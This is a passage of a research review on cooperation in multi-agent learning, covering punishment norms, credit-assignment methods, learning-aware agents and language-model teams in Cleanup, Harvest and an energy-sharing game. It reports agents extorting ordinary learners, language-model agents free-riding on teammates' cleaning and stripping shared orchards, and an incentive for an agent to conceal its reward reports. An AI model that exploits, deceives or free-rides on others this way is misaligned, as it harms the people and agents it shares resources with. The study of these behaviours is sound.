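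This fits the practice account, but an agent punished for eating two different colours may also learn sooner that punishment is related to berries. That would help it comply even if no agent became better at punishing. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding scripted enforcers that catch every offender from the start. If practice is the whole explanation, the pointless rule should then bring no benefit.

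### From poison to social dilemmas

Eating a pink berry isn't defection, because the eater alone bears the harm and berries are abundant. The agent is like the sole owner in the earlier apple example. The improvement over the groups with no rule is therefore good evidence that a prompt sanction can overcome a failure of credit assignment, but it doesn't show that the same failure is why selfish agents do badly in Cleanup or Harvest.

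Agents learned to avoid the harmless berry too, though their only reason to avoid it was to escape punishment. The same fines could therefore presumably restrain an agent whose eating harmed only its neighbours, but they would then also be changing the agent's incentives.

It is less clear who would do the punishing, because the game's rules decided who counted as an offender and awarded 15 points for hitting one. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" and didn't show that punishment would arise without it. If agents lost 20 points for hitting an offender, as they do for hitting anyone else, each would do best to leave enforcement to others. Agents in the earlier games had their own motives, because envy made fining worthwhile in Harvest and the time-out beam in the commons game removed a competitor.

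In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn what counts as an offence and tested them in actual dilemmas. One was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow well only if agents concentrate on cleaning the same kind. Each agent sees a public record of who shot whom and in what circumstances, and learns from it to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour it observes. The agent receives an extra reward for shooting when it predicts that the group would punish the behaviour, and a penalty for shooting when it predicts that the group would not.

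Over ten runs, these groups focused on one kind of pollution more than ordinary learners did and earned more, even after subtracting the losses from being hit. They fired more often than ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from choosing targets better. But the motive to punish was still built in. The game also coloured each agent according to its latest work, which made free-riders easy for enforcers to spot.

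Norms learned in this way also don't necessarily target harmful behaviour, because they develop from whatever agents happened to punish early on. In a second game, berries grow faster when agents plant mostly one colour. Some groups settled on planting mostly blue, even though half the agents prefer to eat red berries and the other half prefer green.

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) call direct rewards for punishing unrealistic. Their agents lose reward each time they punish and get none in return. But the agents need no motive to punish, because they don't decide whether to do it. A separate network identifies which of a neighbour's actions are harmful, and a formula then sets the size of the penalty and the probability of imposing it.

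One of their tests resembles the poison game, except that the harm falls on others. Some agents can eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently lowers the value of common berries from 3 points to 1. Groups earned 439 points in total with the full method and 61 without the network that identifies harmful actions. Ordinary learners that could punish often failed to cooperate across the four games, as one would expect if nobody gains from learning to punish. The network learns which actions reduce the punisher's reward on the same step, so it would probably miss damage that appears 100 steps later.

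The same study gives a simple example in which agents fail to learn to cooperate even though the payoffs favour it. In a repeated public goods game, an agent spends the same amount on punishing others whether or not it contributes, so by the researchers' formula this cost shouldn't affect contributions. When the fine was 0.2, contributing was the better choice by that formula, but agents cooperated fully only if punishing cost 0.4 or less. Tang and colleagues conclude that a high cost hinders learning. This may be because spending on punishment varies with what the others do, which makes it harder for an agent to detect the benefit of its own contribution.

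### When enforcement is already reliable

Some recent experiments measure how quickly a newcomer learns rules that a community already enforces. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. The environment immediately flags and penalizes every violation, so agents have to learn only to comply, not to punish.

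Language models had 200 steps to work out the rule. The stronger ones improved their stated beliefs about it mainly in the first 50 steps, then stopped improving before they reached the correct answer, even though they kept breaking the rule and being penalized for it. They learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others penalized, and almost nothing from watching others comply. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, later completed its tasks without a violation in 55 per cent of test episodes on a familiar map.

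Learning is harder when the sanction doesn't identify the offence. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a community of language models punish a newcomer by refusing to share answers with it. Newcomers with only a record of past rounds mostly failed to learn the community's rule. Those with an added component for inferring rules did better, but they also copied its irrelevant habits, even when copying carried a penalty.

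Reinforcement learners did poorly in NormGym despite the perfect enforcement. Deep Q-networks trained from scratch on each rule for a million steps completed their tasks without a violation in only 8 or 13 per cent of episodes, depending on the type of network. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the weaker type completed its tasks in every episode, compared with 11 per cent of episodes when the penalties applied. With the penalties, it may have learned that moving around was risky before it learned which moves broke the rule. Training was also very short compared with the berry game, where agents were still improving after several hundred million steps.

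## Improving the learner instead of its preferences

In the berry game, punishment gave agents an early signal in place of a late one. A designer could instead leave the rewards unchanged and give agents a learning method that handles delay better. If selfish agents fail to cooperate because of poor credit assignment, this should make them cooperate more while they still maximize only their own rewards.

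Some of an action's delayed effects arrive within the same episode. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest runs short of apples a few hundred steps later, and with a better memory it might connect the two events. But its neighbours also learn from what it did and behave differently in later episodes. An independent learner has no way to connect that change with its own earlier overharvesting.

### A key, some apples and a door

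Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, studied delay within an episode using a single agent and a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts near a key, but picking it up earns no reward. The agent then spends a long time collecting apples worth 5 points each. At the end it reaches a door with a reward behind it, and it can open the door only if it picked up the key.

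Discounting makes the value of the key hard to learn. In related tasks the apple phase lasted 30 seconds, or 450 steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward that far away to 1 per cent of its size. Without discounting, the learning signal is noisy because the number of apples varies between episodes for reasons unrelated to the key. Hung and colleagues show that when this variation is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of learning is inversely proportional to the variance of the apple rewards. Ordinary agents with no discounting learned to take the key when apple rewards varied little, but did worse as the variance grew.

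One remedy is *return redistribution*. The method in *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict an episode's total reward and then splits the prediction into contributions from each step. Suppose the apples bring 50 points on average, the door brings 10, and the agent takes the key in a fifth of episodes. The prediction starts at 52, rises to 60 if the agent takes the key and falls to 50 if it walks past. A simple version of the method would reward taking the key with 8 points and penalize walking past it by 2. Opening the door would bring no further reward, because the prediction already includes its 10 points. If the predictions are accurate, each episode's total reward stays the same, so the agent's best policy does not change.

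When the delay grew from 10 to 50 steps, RUDDER's learning time barely changed, while a learner that averages complete returns took nearly seven times as long. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) also describes a cruder related method, which gives every step an equal share of the return.

Hung and colleagues' own method, *temporal value transport*, relies on the agent's memory. An agent at the door can predict its reward better if it recalls whether it took the key. When the agent retrieves a memory strongly enough, the algorithm adds part of the agent's current value estimate to the reward for the remembered steps. If the estimate is 10, the agent puts 80 per cent of its attention on the moment it took the key, and the transport factor is 0.9, then taking the key earns an extra 7.2 points. The algorithm skips recent steps, which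 ordinary learning can handle.

At first the agent took the key only by accident, but those few episodes were enough for it to start learning. It learned to fetch the key reliably, and none of the comparison agents did. The method also worked when every outcome was a loss. In a task with two keys, the agent lost 1 point at the end if it had taken the red key, 10 if it had taken the blue one and 20 if it had taken neither, and it learned to limit the loss.

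### What a selfish agent would learn

These experiments involved one agent at a time, so they don't show how a selfish group would behave with the same learning method, but the earlier apple example suggests what to expect. Eating the apple gave a reward of 1 immediately, and the orchard lost 3 apples about 100 steps later. With an accurate redistribution and no discounting, a sole owner would receive 1 − 3 = −2 for eating the apple and would soon learn to stop, while one of five sharers would bear only a fifth of the loss, receive 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and take less time to learn to eat it than without the redistribution.

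Temporal value transport can also make an agent more patient. Without it, even the sole owner should eat at a discount factor of 0.95. If the algorithm carried back 90 per cent of the value of the 3 later apples, they would count for 2.7 and the owner should refrain. Unlike potential-based shaping, the algorithm doesn't cancel this extra reward later, so it can change the agent's best policy. The sharer should still eat, however, because the algorithm would carry back a loss of only 0.54.

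Better credit assignment could make a group do worse in a game where defection brings more reward. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, measured the payoffs in a two-player version of Harvest. Each agent earned about 0.3 per step if both cooperated and 0.06 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 0.9 and its partner earned −0.01. If these were the only policies available, a selfish learner that understood the game perfectly would defect. Defectors shot their partners as well as stripping the orchard, so the figures don't show how much reward overeating alone would bring. In Gathering, too, agents became more aggressive when they gave more weight to later rewards.

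These methods are more likely to help in the berry game. A poisoned agent that eats every 5 steps loses 60 points over 100 steps, so redistribution could turn the 4 points for a pink berry into a loss of 56. If agents then avoided pink berries without punishment, that would be strong evidence that credit assignment had been the obstacle. The game with red and green mushrooms would be another good test, because selfish agents failed to learn the behaviour that would have earned them the most.

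Harvest adds two problems that Key-to-Door lacks. Return redistribution, like ordinary learning, can attribute damage done by an agent's neighbours to the agent's own actions. Temporal value transport also works only if the agent needs a memory to predict its reward. An agent looking at a bare patch can see that no apples will grow there, so it may never recall who ate the last one.

An agent may not reach a good outcome even if it correctly links its own rewards to the actions that produced them. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that games with mixed motives have many poor equilibria. The equilibrium a group reaches depends partly on how the agents respond to one another as they learn.

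### Consequences in later episodes

Suppose an agent in Cleanup does all the cleaning in one episode. Its partner learns that it can eat without cleaning, and cleans less in the next episode. Return redistribution can't link this change to the first agent's cleaning, because neither episode's record contains both the cause and the effect.

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let Q-learners choose partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing what each candidate did in its last game. A defector then misses later games within the same episode, so an ordinary learner can learn that defecting reduces its reward, without any change to the learning method or the payoffs of the dilemma. The agents first learned to defect, then to pick cooperators and exploit them, and later to retaliate. After about 15,000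 episodes they mostly cooperated. With random partners, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

*Learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA, changes the learner instead. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the settings of two agents' policies, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ their returns. An ordinary policy-gradient learner increases $J_1$ while treating $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent maximises the return it will get after the other agent has taken a learning step of size $\alpha$, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*:

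$$J_1\left(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \alpha\,\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

If each policy has only one setting, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}$$

with the derivatives of $J_1$ taken at the other agent's updated policy. An independent learner has only the first term. The second is large when the first agent's behaviour strongly affects what the other learns, and what the other learns matters a lot to the first agent's return.

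A Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the difference. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 2 and being exploited −1. Agent A cooperates with probability $p$ after its partner has cooperated, and defects after its partner has defected. The partner cooperates with probability $y$ in each round. Over a long game, A earns an average of $y(2-p)$ per round and the partner earns $y(2p-1)$.

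If A treats $y$ as fixed, reciprocating only lowers its reward, so it learns to reduce $p$. But the partner learns to cooperate when $p$ is above 0.5 and to defect when it is below, so reducing $p$ eventually leaves both with nothing. When $p$ and $y$ are both 0.5, the ordinary gradient for $p$ is −0.5 and the extra LOLA term is $\alpha \times 1.5 \times 2 = 3\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 1/6, the sum is positive and a LOLA agent learns to reciprocate more, although it still maximizes only its own reward.

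The Schelling diagrams showed that defecting was profitable against other agents with fixed policies. Once an agent accounts for its effect on what others learn, defection may no longer earn it the most, so the selfish choice may change even though the rewards in each episode are the same.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, in which each agent copies the other's last move. But an agent that accounts for how its partner learns can be less generous than this. In the example, setting $p$ to 0.6 is enough to teach an ordinary learner to cooperate every time. A then earns 1.4 per round and the partner only 0.2, whereas each would earn 1 if both cooperated.

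### Treating many episodes as one

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found this kind of extortion in their experiments. They join many episodes into one long episode, during which the other agents update their policies. The learning-aware agent remembers earlier episodes and learns from rewards across the whole sequence, so it can learn by trial and error that its current actions affect how others behave later. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need to know the other agents' policy parameters or calculate second derivatives.

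The other agents make this harder by learning from several games at a time. Suppose a partner plays 16 games in parallel and then updates its policy using all of them. The learning-aware agent gives up 1 point to reward the partner's cooperation in one game, and this shifts the partner's policy enough to bring in an extra 0.1 points in each of the next 16 games. The agent gains 1.6 points, more than the 1 it gave up. But an agent that followed only the one game would see a loss of 1 and a gain of 0.1.

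Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each action with the rewards from the rest of its own game and from all $B$ parallel games in later episodes:

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(G_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b=1}^{B} G^{(b)}_{\text{later}}\right)$$

Here $G_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in the current game and $G^{(b)}_{\text{later}}$ is its reward from game $b$ in later episodes. In the example, the decision's effects on current and later reward add up to (−1 + 1.6)/16, which is positive.

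In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way extorted ordinary learners but cooperated with one another. When the researchers replaced the rule with one that ignored the parallel games, the whole group defected. An earlier learning-aware method, which gave too much weight to the current episode, also led to defection. The game's rewards did not change, so the contrast is good evidence that assigning credit correctly across episodes can produce cooperation.

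But it worked only in mixed groups. Groups of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because their members no longer saw anyone learn from one episode to the next. In mixed groups, the presence of ordinary learners gave learning-aware agents an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and the presence of other learning-aware agents gave them an incentive to move from extortion to cooperation. The researchers explain LOLA's success in a similar way. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

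The same paper introduces CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which either agent can briefly freeze the other. Again, agents learned only from their own apples. Learning-aware agents earned more than agents trained with the earlier methods, froze each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly. When they played with ordinary learners, they got those learners to do most of the cleaning, but the ordinary learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods.

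These results cover five training runs and only two players. In a group of five, each agent has less influence on what the others learn, and several agents may try to influence the others at once. The ordinary learners also had a head start, because they would have learned too slowly from scratch.

### Learning to pay another agent

An agent can also influence what others learn by giving them some of its own reward. Suppose agent A gives its partner 1.2 points each time the partner cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Cooperating normally lowers the partner's payoff by 1 point, so the partner now gains 0.2. A gains 2 points from the partner's cooperation and keeps 0.8.

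Paying benefits A only after the partner has learned to respond. If the partner starts by cooperating in 10 per cent of rounds, A's payments lower its return by 0.12 points per round and change nothing during that episode, because the partner would have cooperated in those rounds anyway. An ordinary learner would therefore stop paying. Letting agents pay one another thus creates another problem of delayed reward.

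Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, deal with this by having the payer look past the partner's next update. The payer learns a function that sets the payment for each of the other agents' actions. If $\eta$ is a setting of that function and $\beta$ the recipient's learning rate, the payer's return after the update changes with $\eta$ by

$$\beta\,\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial^2 J_j}{\partial \eta\,\partial \theta_j}$$

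where $i$ is the payer, $j$ the recipient, and $J_j$ includes the payments. This is the extra term from LOLA with the payment in place of the agent's own policy. In the ideal version the payer knows the recipient's policy and gradients, and otherwise it has to estimate them from behaviour. The payer still cares only about its own reward, but its payments change what is best for the recipient. The method therefore addresses credit assignment for the payer and incentives for the recipient.

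Altmann and colleagues tested how well such payments work when the size of the rewards changes during training. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. Multiplying all four rewards by 10 leaves the dilemma the same, but an agent then gives up 10 points by cooperating instead of 1. The learned payments worked at the original scale and did worse after such changes.

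Slow learning may not be the main reason. The researchers capped payments at 3 points in this game. If they kept that cap when they multiplied rewards by 10 or more, no permitted payment could have made cooperation worthwhile. They also tested inequity aversion with a guilt weight of 0.05, which was too weak even at the original scale. Without smoothing over time, the weight must exceed 1/3 to remove the temptation to exploit a cooperator in this game.

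The DRIVE method doesn't wait for the recipient to learn. When an agent does at least as well as its critic predicted, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts its reply from its own reward. If a defector earning 0 meets a cooperator averaging −3, the reply is −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. This remains true when all rewards grow or shrink together.

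In tests that included Harvest with 12 agents, with 20 runs per setting, DRIVE mostly kept its level of cooperation as rewards changed, dipping briefly when they shrank almost to zero. But DRIVE gives agents new rewards instead of helping them learn from the old ones. In Harvest, an agent that eats an apple and receives no reports from others ends up with the lowest average reward among the neighbours it can see. This makes every apple less attractive, even one from a dense patch.

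The method also relies on agents reporting honestly. Altmann and colleagues argue that a defector gains no lasting advantage by keeping quiet, but in their two-player analysis a defector that keeps quiet avoids the penalty entirely. An agent that could choose whether to report would therefore have a selfish reason to keep quiet.

### Imagining the other agent's rewards

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then uses its own value estimates to calculate what it would earn if the two swapped actions, and adds this to its ordinary estimate as a stand-in for the partner's reward. The method uses no payments or reports.

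Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. An agent that gives both estimates equal weight values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, the values are 4 and 2. The agent therefore always cooperates, just as it would if it cared equally about both players' rewards. Morri and colleagues stress that they don't modify the rewards, but their method still changes what the agent tries to achieve.

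Selfish partners exploited the cooperative agent. Against a partner trained with PPO, it earned 0.7 per round and the partner earned 3.7. The researchers therefore added a second policy, which subtracts the partner's estimated reward instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and tracks how far the partner's behaviour falls short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the shortfall passes a threshold, the agent switches to the second policy for a fixed number of steps.

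The table shows the combined rewards when different agents played with a PPO learner. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10 and gain by slightly undercutting the other. The switching agent learned both its policies while playing.

| PPO learner's partner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Traveler's Dilemma | CleanUp-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another PPO learner | 2 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
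| Cooperative agent | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Switching agent | 5.99 | 7.98 | 16.8 | 16 |
| Highest possible | 6 | 8 | 20 | not reported |

In the matrix games, the PPO agent learned to cooperate without any change to its rewards or learning method. Its partner retaliated within the same episode, so the agent could learn the consequences of defecting.

Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-lite. The PPO learner removed more waste when its partner switched policies (189 units, compared with 160 with either of the other partners), but the pair earned less than with the cooperative agent. The differences are also uncertain, because each figure averages five runs and the totals for two PPO learners and for the cooperative pairing both have a reported spread of 5. The method may suit matrix games better because it swaps the agents' actions but not their positions, so an agent in the orchard imagines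 making its partner's cleaning move from the orchard rather than from where its partner is.

The comparison of ordinary learners in CleanUp-lite gives more direct evidence on whether a better learner is enough. Two selfish agents using the soft actor-critic algorithm earned about as much in total as a pair trained with QMIX, which learns from the pair's combined reward. Selfish PPO learners earned the least. In this small game, changing the learning method raised the group's reward without changing the agents' preferences.

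Better credit assignment is only one possible explanation. Soft actor-critic also encourages varied behaviour and reuses old experience, either of which could help an agent discover cleaning. The researchers tuned every algorithm for the highest combined reward, which favours settings that happen to produce cooperation. With only two players, as in the earlier tests, cleaning may already have been in an agent's own interest.

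## Language-model agents in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules

The learners in the earlier experiments learn the consequences of their actions by adjusting a neural network over thousands of episodes. A language-model agent can instead read about a delayed consequence, or write it down after seeing it once, and take it into account on its next move. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts such agents into new versions of Cleanup and Harvest. The models' weights stay fixed during play. Agents learn only through the text they carry from one attempt to the next, so they assign credit partly through explicit reasoning.

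### Hidden rules and written notes

The researchers hide some of the rules and draw new ones for each episode from tens of millions of combinations. In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. An agent must lighten dark waste twice before clearing it, and each stage needs a different tool. Agents make tools by picking up two items in sequence, and there are four kinds of item. Of the 16 possible sequences, one makes a tool that lightens dark waste, one makes a tool that lightens medium waste, five make tools that each clear light waste of one colour, and nine do nothing.

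In OpenHarvest, apples grow in six coloured patches and pass through three stages of ripeness. An apple's colour and stage determine how many points it is worth, up to 1, and how fast its tree cell regrows. The stage worth the most points isn't necessarily the one at which the cell regrows fastest.

Each team was five copies of one model. The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and five open models. Each team played three episodes of each game with different maps and rules, which the researchers call seeds. An episode had five trials of up to 400 steps. The river or orchard reset after each trial, but the map and hidden rules stayed the same.

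Each agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares and its own score. It can't see other agents' scores or notes, or talk to them. The software records what the agent's own actions have revealed about the rules, and the agent keeps separate notes on how to play. After each trial, it condenses these notes into a short list of lessons for the next trial.

An episode therefore lasts at most 2,000 steps, whereas Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million. The agents still had to practice cleaning. Most teams needed about 60 or 70 steps to clear their first tile in the first trial, and between 10 and 25 in later trials. Teams of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, needed 324 steps in the first trial, and their agents often lost a working tool by picking up another item.

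### Fewer agents clean the river

Almost every team earned more in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first, but several then lost part of the gain. Over the five trials, cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents in nearly every team. Guo and colleagues measure this with the *effective number of cleaners*,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the tiles its team cleared. If five agents clear 20 tiles each, every share is 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one clears 60 and the others 10 each, it falls to 2.5, although everyone still helps and the river is just as clean. It is also 2.5 if one agent clears 30 tiles and the others 5 each, which is only half as much cleaning. The measure alone therefore can't distinguish a sensible division of labour from free-riding.

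The researchers distinguished specialisation from free-riding by comparing total cleaning in the second and fifth trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning a lot, and their returns held up or rose, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

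As described, both measures count only the tiles that agents clear and ignore the lightening that has to come first. In one of the second trials, a GPT-6-Sol agent with a partial view saw one teammate clear 12 tiles, another lighten 11 and a third lighten 4. The formula would count only one of these three working agents. Some of the apparent concentration could therefore come from agents specialising in different tools.

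Some agents decided to leave the work to others. After a second trial, one GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without going near the river, and that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". A teammate in the same trial cleared 49 tiles and ate no apples.

Guo and colleagues suggest that agents drifted into free-riding partly because they misunderstood why they had succeeded. An agent sees only its own apples, so after a good trial it may credit its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow. The researchers didn't test this interpretation, and some of the notes they quote don't fit it. One GPT-6-Sol agent recorded that it ate 44 apples "while others cleaned", up from 12 in the first trial. A teammate planned to let three named agents do most of the cleaning. Both agents knew that the apples depended on cleaning, and the prompt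 had also stated that apples grow only if the river is clean enough. They may have wrongly assumed that the others would keep cleaning, when copies of the same model could easily make the same assumption about them.

The incentives also favoured having only a few cleaners. To draw Schelling diagrams, the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In OpenCleanup, an agent earned more by defecting when it was among four cooperators, but more by cooperating when it was among four defectors, because there are few or no apples without a cleaner. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so selfish agents that understood the game would also end up with some members cleaning and others not. However, the falling returns suggest that in several teams too many agents stopped cleaning.

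### The orchard runs out in every trial

In OpenHarvest, no team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Most teams stripped it early in all five trials and earned little more than a scripted agent that ate apples as fast as possible. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard productive for much longer than any other model. The last column of this table is each team's points per agent divided by its points per apple.

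| Team | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at best-paying stage | Points per apple | Points per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Other six models | 63–76% | 35–46% | 0.61–0.69 | 8.3–9.3 | 13.5–14.4 |

Claude's agents ate only about two more apples each than the other models' agents. Most of their advantage came from picking apples when they were worth the most. The other agents had learned nearly as many of the payoffs but often ate apples too early, perhaps because an agent that waits for an apple to ripen risks losing it to another agent.

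Guo and colleagues credit Claude with correctly inferring that it should wait for apples to regrow. After the first trial, one of its agents noted that it and a teammate had eaten a patch bare by step 64 and that the patch had not regrown. It resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch. Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that restraint was rarely worthwhile because "rivals", which were copies of the same model, took the apples they left. The orchards then began to run out sooner.

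This change separates knowing about a delayed consequence from having a reason to act on it. When a reinforcement learner strips a patch, an observer can't easily tell whether it has failed to connect its eating with the later shortage or would gain by eating anyway. Claude's agents knew of the connection because the researchers had stated in the prompt that a patch eaten bare never grows back, and the agents had acted on it for a while. Then their estimate of who would get the later apples changed. This put them in the position of the sharer in the earlier apple example, who gains by eating however well it foresees the damage.

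A small loss of trust can be enough to end restraint. Suppose an apple is worth 1 point to an agent now, or 2 points later if nobody else takes it first. Waiting is better if the apple has a more than even chance of surviving. If each of four neighbours leaves it alone with probability 0.9, it survives 66 per cent of the time and the agent should wait. At 0.8, it survives only 41 per cent of the time and the agent should eat it. The incentive to defect was stronger in the measured game, where the Schelling diagram showed a defector earning more than a cooperator even when all four others cooperated.

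The results are harder to interpret for the models that stripped the orchard from the start. They had read the same regrowth rule but may not have been able to plan with it. The experiments didn't include a single-agent control, which Perolat and colleagues had used to show that their learner could harvest sustainably by itself, so we can't tell whether these weaker models could have preserved an orchard of their own.

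### Five different models in one team

Guo and colleagues also formed teams in which a different model controlled each agent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol played alongside three of the open models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning, while Claude did a growing share of the work. Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most from the mixing. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

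In OpenHarvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as teams of the other four models did. Claude still waited for apples to reach their best stage but stopped leaving them to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the others. One of its agents wrote that apples it held back "mostly go to others". Another had used the beam, which sends its target back to a starting point for 12 steps, on the agent it blamed for stripping the patches. It reported that one or two hits hadn't stopped that agent.

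A single agent can make more difference in OpenCleanup because its work produces apples that wouldn't otherwise exist, and it can eat some of them. In OpenHarvest, when an agent holds back, others mostly eat the apples it leaves. Self-interest may also explain why Claude kept cleaning the river. In the Schelling diagram, a lone cooperator in OpenCleanup earned more than it would have by defecting, so Claude might have earned even less if it had stopped cleaning. An experimenter could test this by replacing Claude with an agent that never cleans and comparing the scores.

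### How much the scores and notes can show

With only three episodes per game, an unusually easy map or set of rules could change a model's average considerably. The models also used different reasoning settings, so the ranking compares models in particular configurations. For example, the researchers switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning because it ran too long.

The notes are useful because they record what an agent concluded from a trial before the next one began, and the agent rereads them while playing. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little effect on its actions. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to clear a stretch of waste quickly in the third trial and then cleared nothing. Editing the notes would be a better test of their effect. If deleting the lesson about rivals made Claude's agents hold back again, that would be good evidence that the lesson had caused them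 to stop holding back.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of a game where members must contribute to avert a shared loss, describes a further weakness of single-model teams. When all the players are copies of one model, an agent that responds to the stakes can behave exactly like one that follows a fixed rule. The study also paired models with scripted partners that made every contribution a loss. No model stopped contributing altogether, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Claude's steady cleaning in the mixed team could be a habit of this kind. Habit is a less likely explanation for its behaviour in OpenHarvest, where it held back at first and stopped as it saw what the others did.

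### Draining a shared energy reserve

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Draining the Energy Commons*, using a game that requires no navigation or aiming. Four copies of a model each manage a household's electricity for 24 rounds. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night, so together the four fall 11 kilowatt-hours short. They can draw on a shared reserve, buy electricity from the grid at a high cost, or switch off part of their demand. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full.

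The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. All three model families kept it at or near half full when it could regain at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, but overdrew it when the maximum was 10 or 9.17. At 9.17, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, and the households then had to buy most of their missing energy late in the game. Each household could switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours a night, and cutting about half a kilowatt-hour each would have brought demand down to 9.17.

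Unlike in OpenHarvest, selfishness alone doesn't explain this depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues approximated what selfish households would do if each maximised its own discounted service. These households preserved the reserve in all the main conditions when the discount factor was 0.95 per round, but at 0.90 they drained it about as much as the language models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, although the researchers stress that limited planning, a partial understanding of the refill rule and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern.

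The prompt's description of the refill makes a partial understanding seem especially likely. According to the prompt, more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full. Below the half-full level, however, the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties. At the lowest refill rate, a reserve of 30 kilowatt-hours gains 9.17, one of 10 gains about 5.1, and an empty one gains nothing. An agent that took the description literally would expect an almost empty reserve to recover fastest. The prompt did include a warning that heavy use would reduce future capacity, and it gave the expected inflow for the current round. But the agents had no notes or record of earlier rounds to show them that the inflow was shrinking.

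Longer reasoning reduced depletion for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3. Gemini's depletion, measured as how far the reserve fell below its half-full level on average, dropped from 46 to 10 per cent. Gemini's agents had the same incentives in both conditions, so at least part of their original failure must have come from not working out what to do.

### Programs that control every agent

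A language model can also write a policy as a computer program instead of choosing each move. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write a program for a ten-agent version of Cleanup, test it, and revise it three times based on the results. The program can read the whole map and call ready-made functions for finding a path to an apple, so the agents don't have to learn to move or aim by trial and error.

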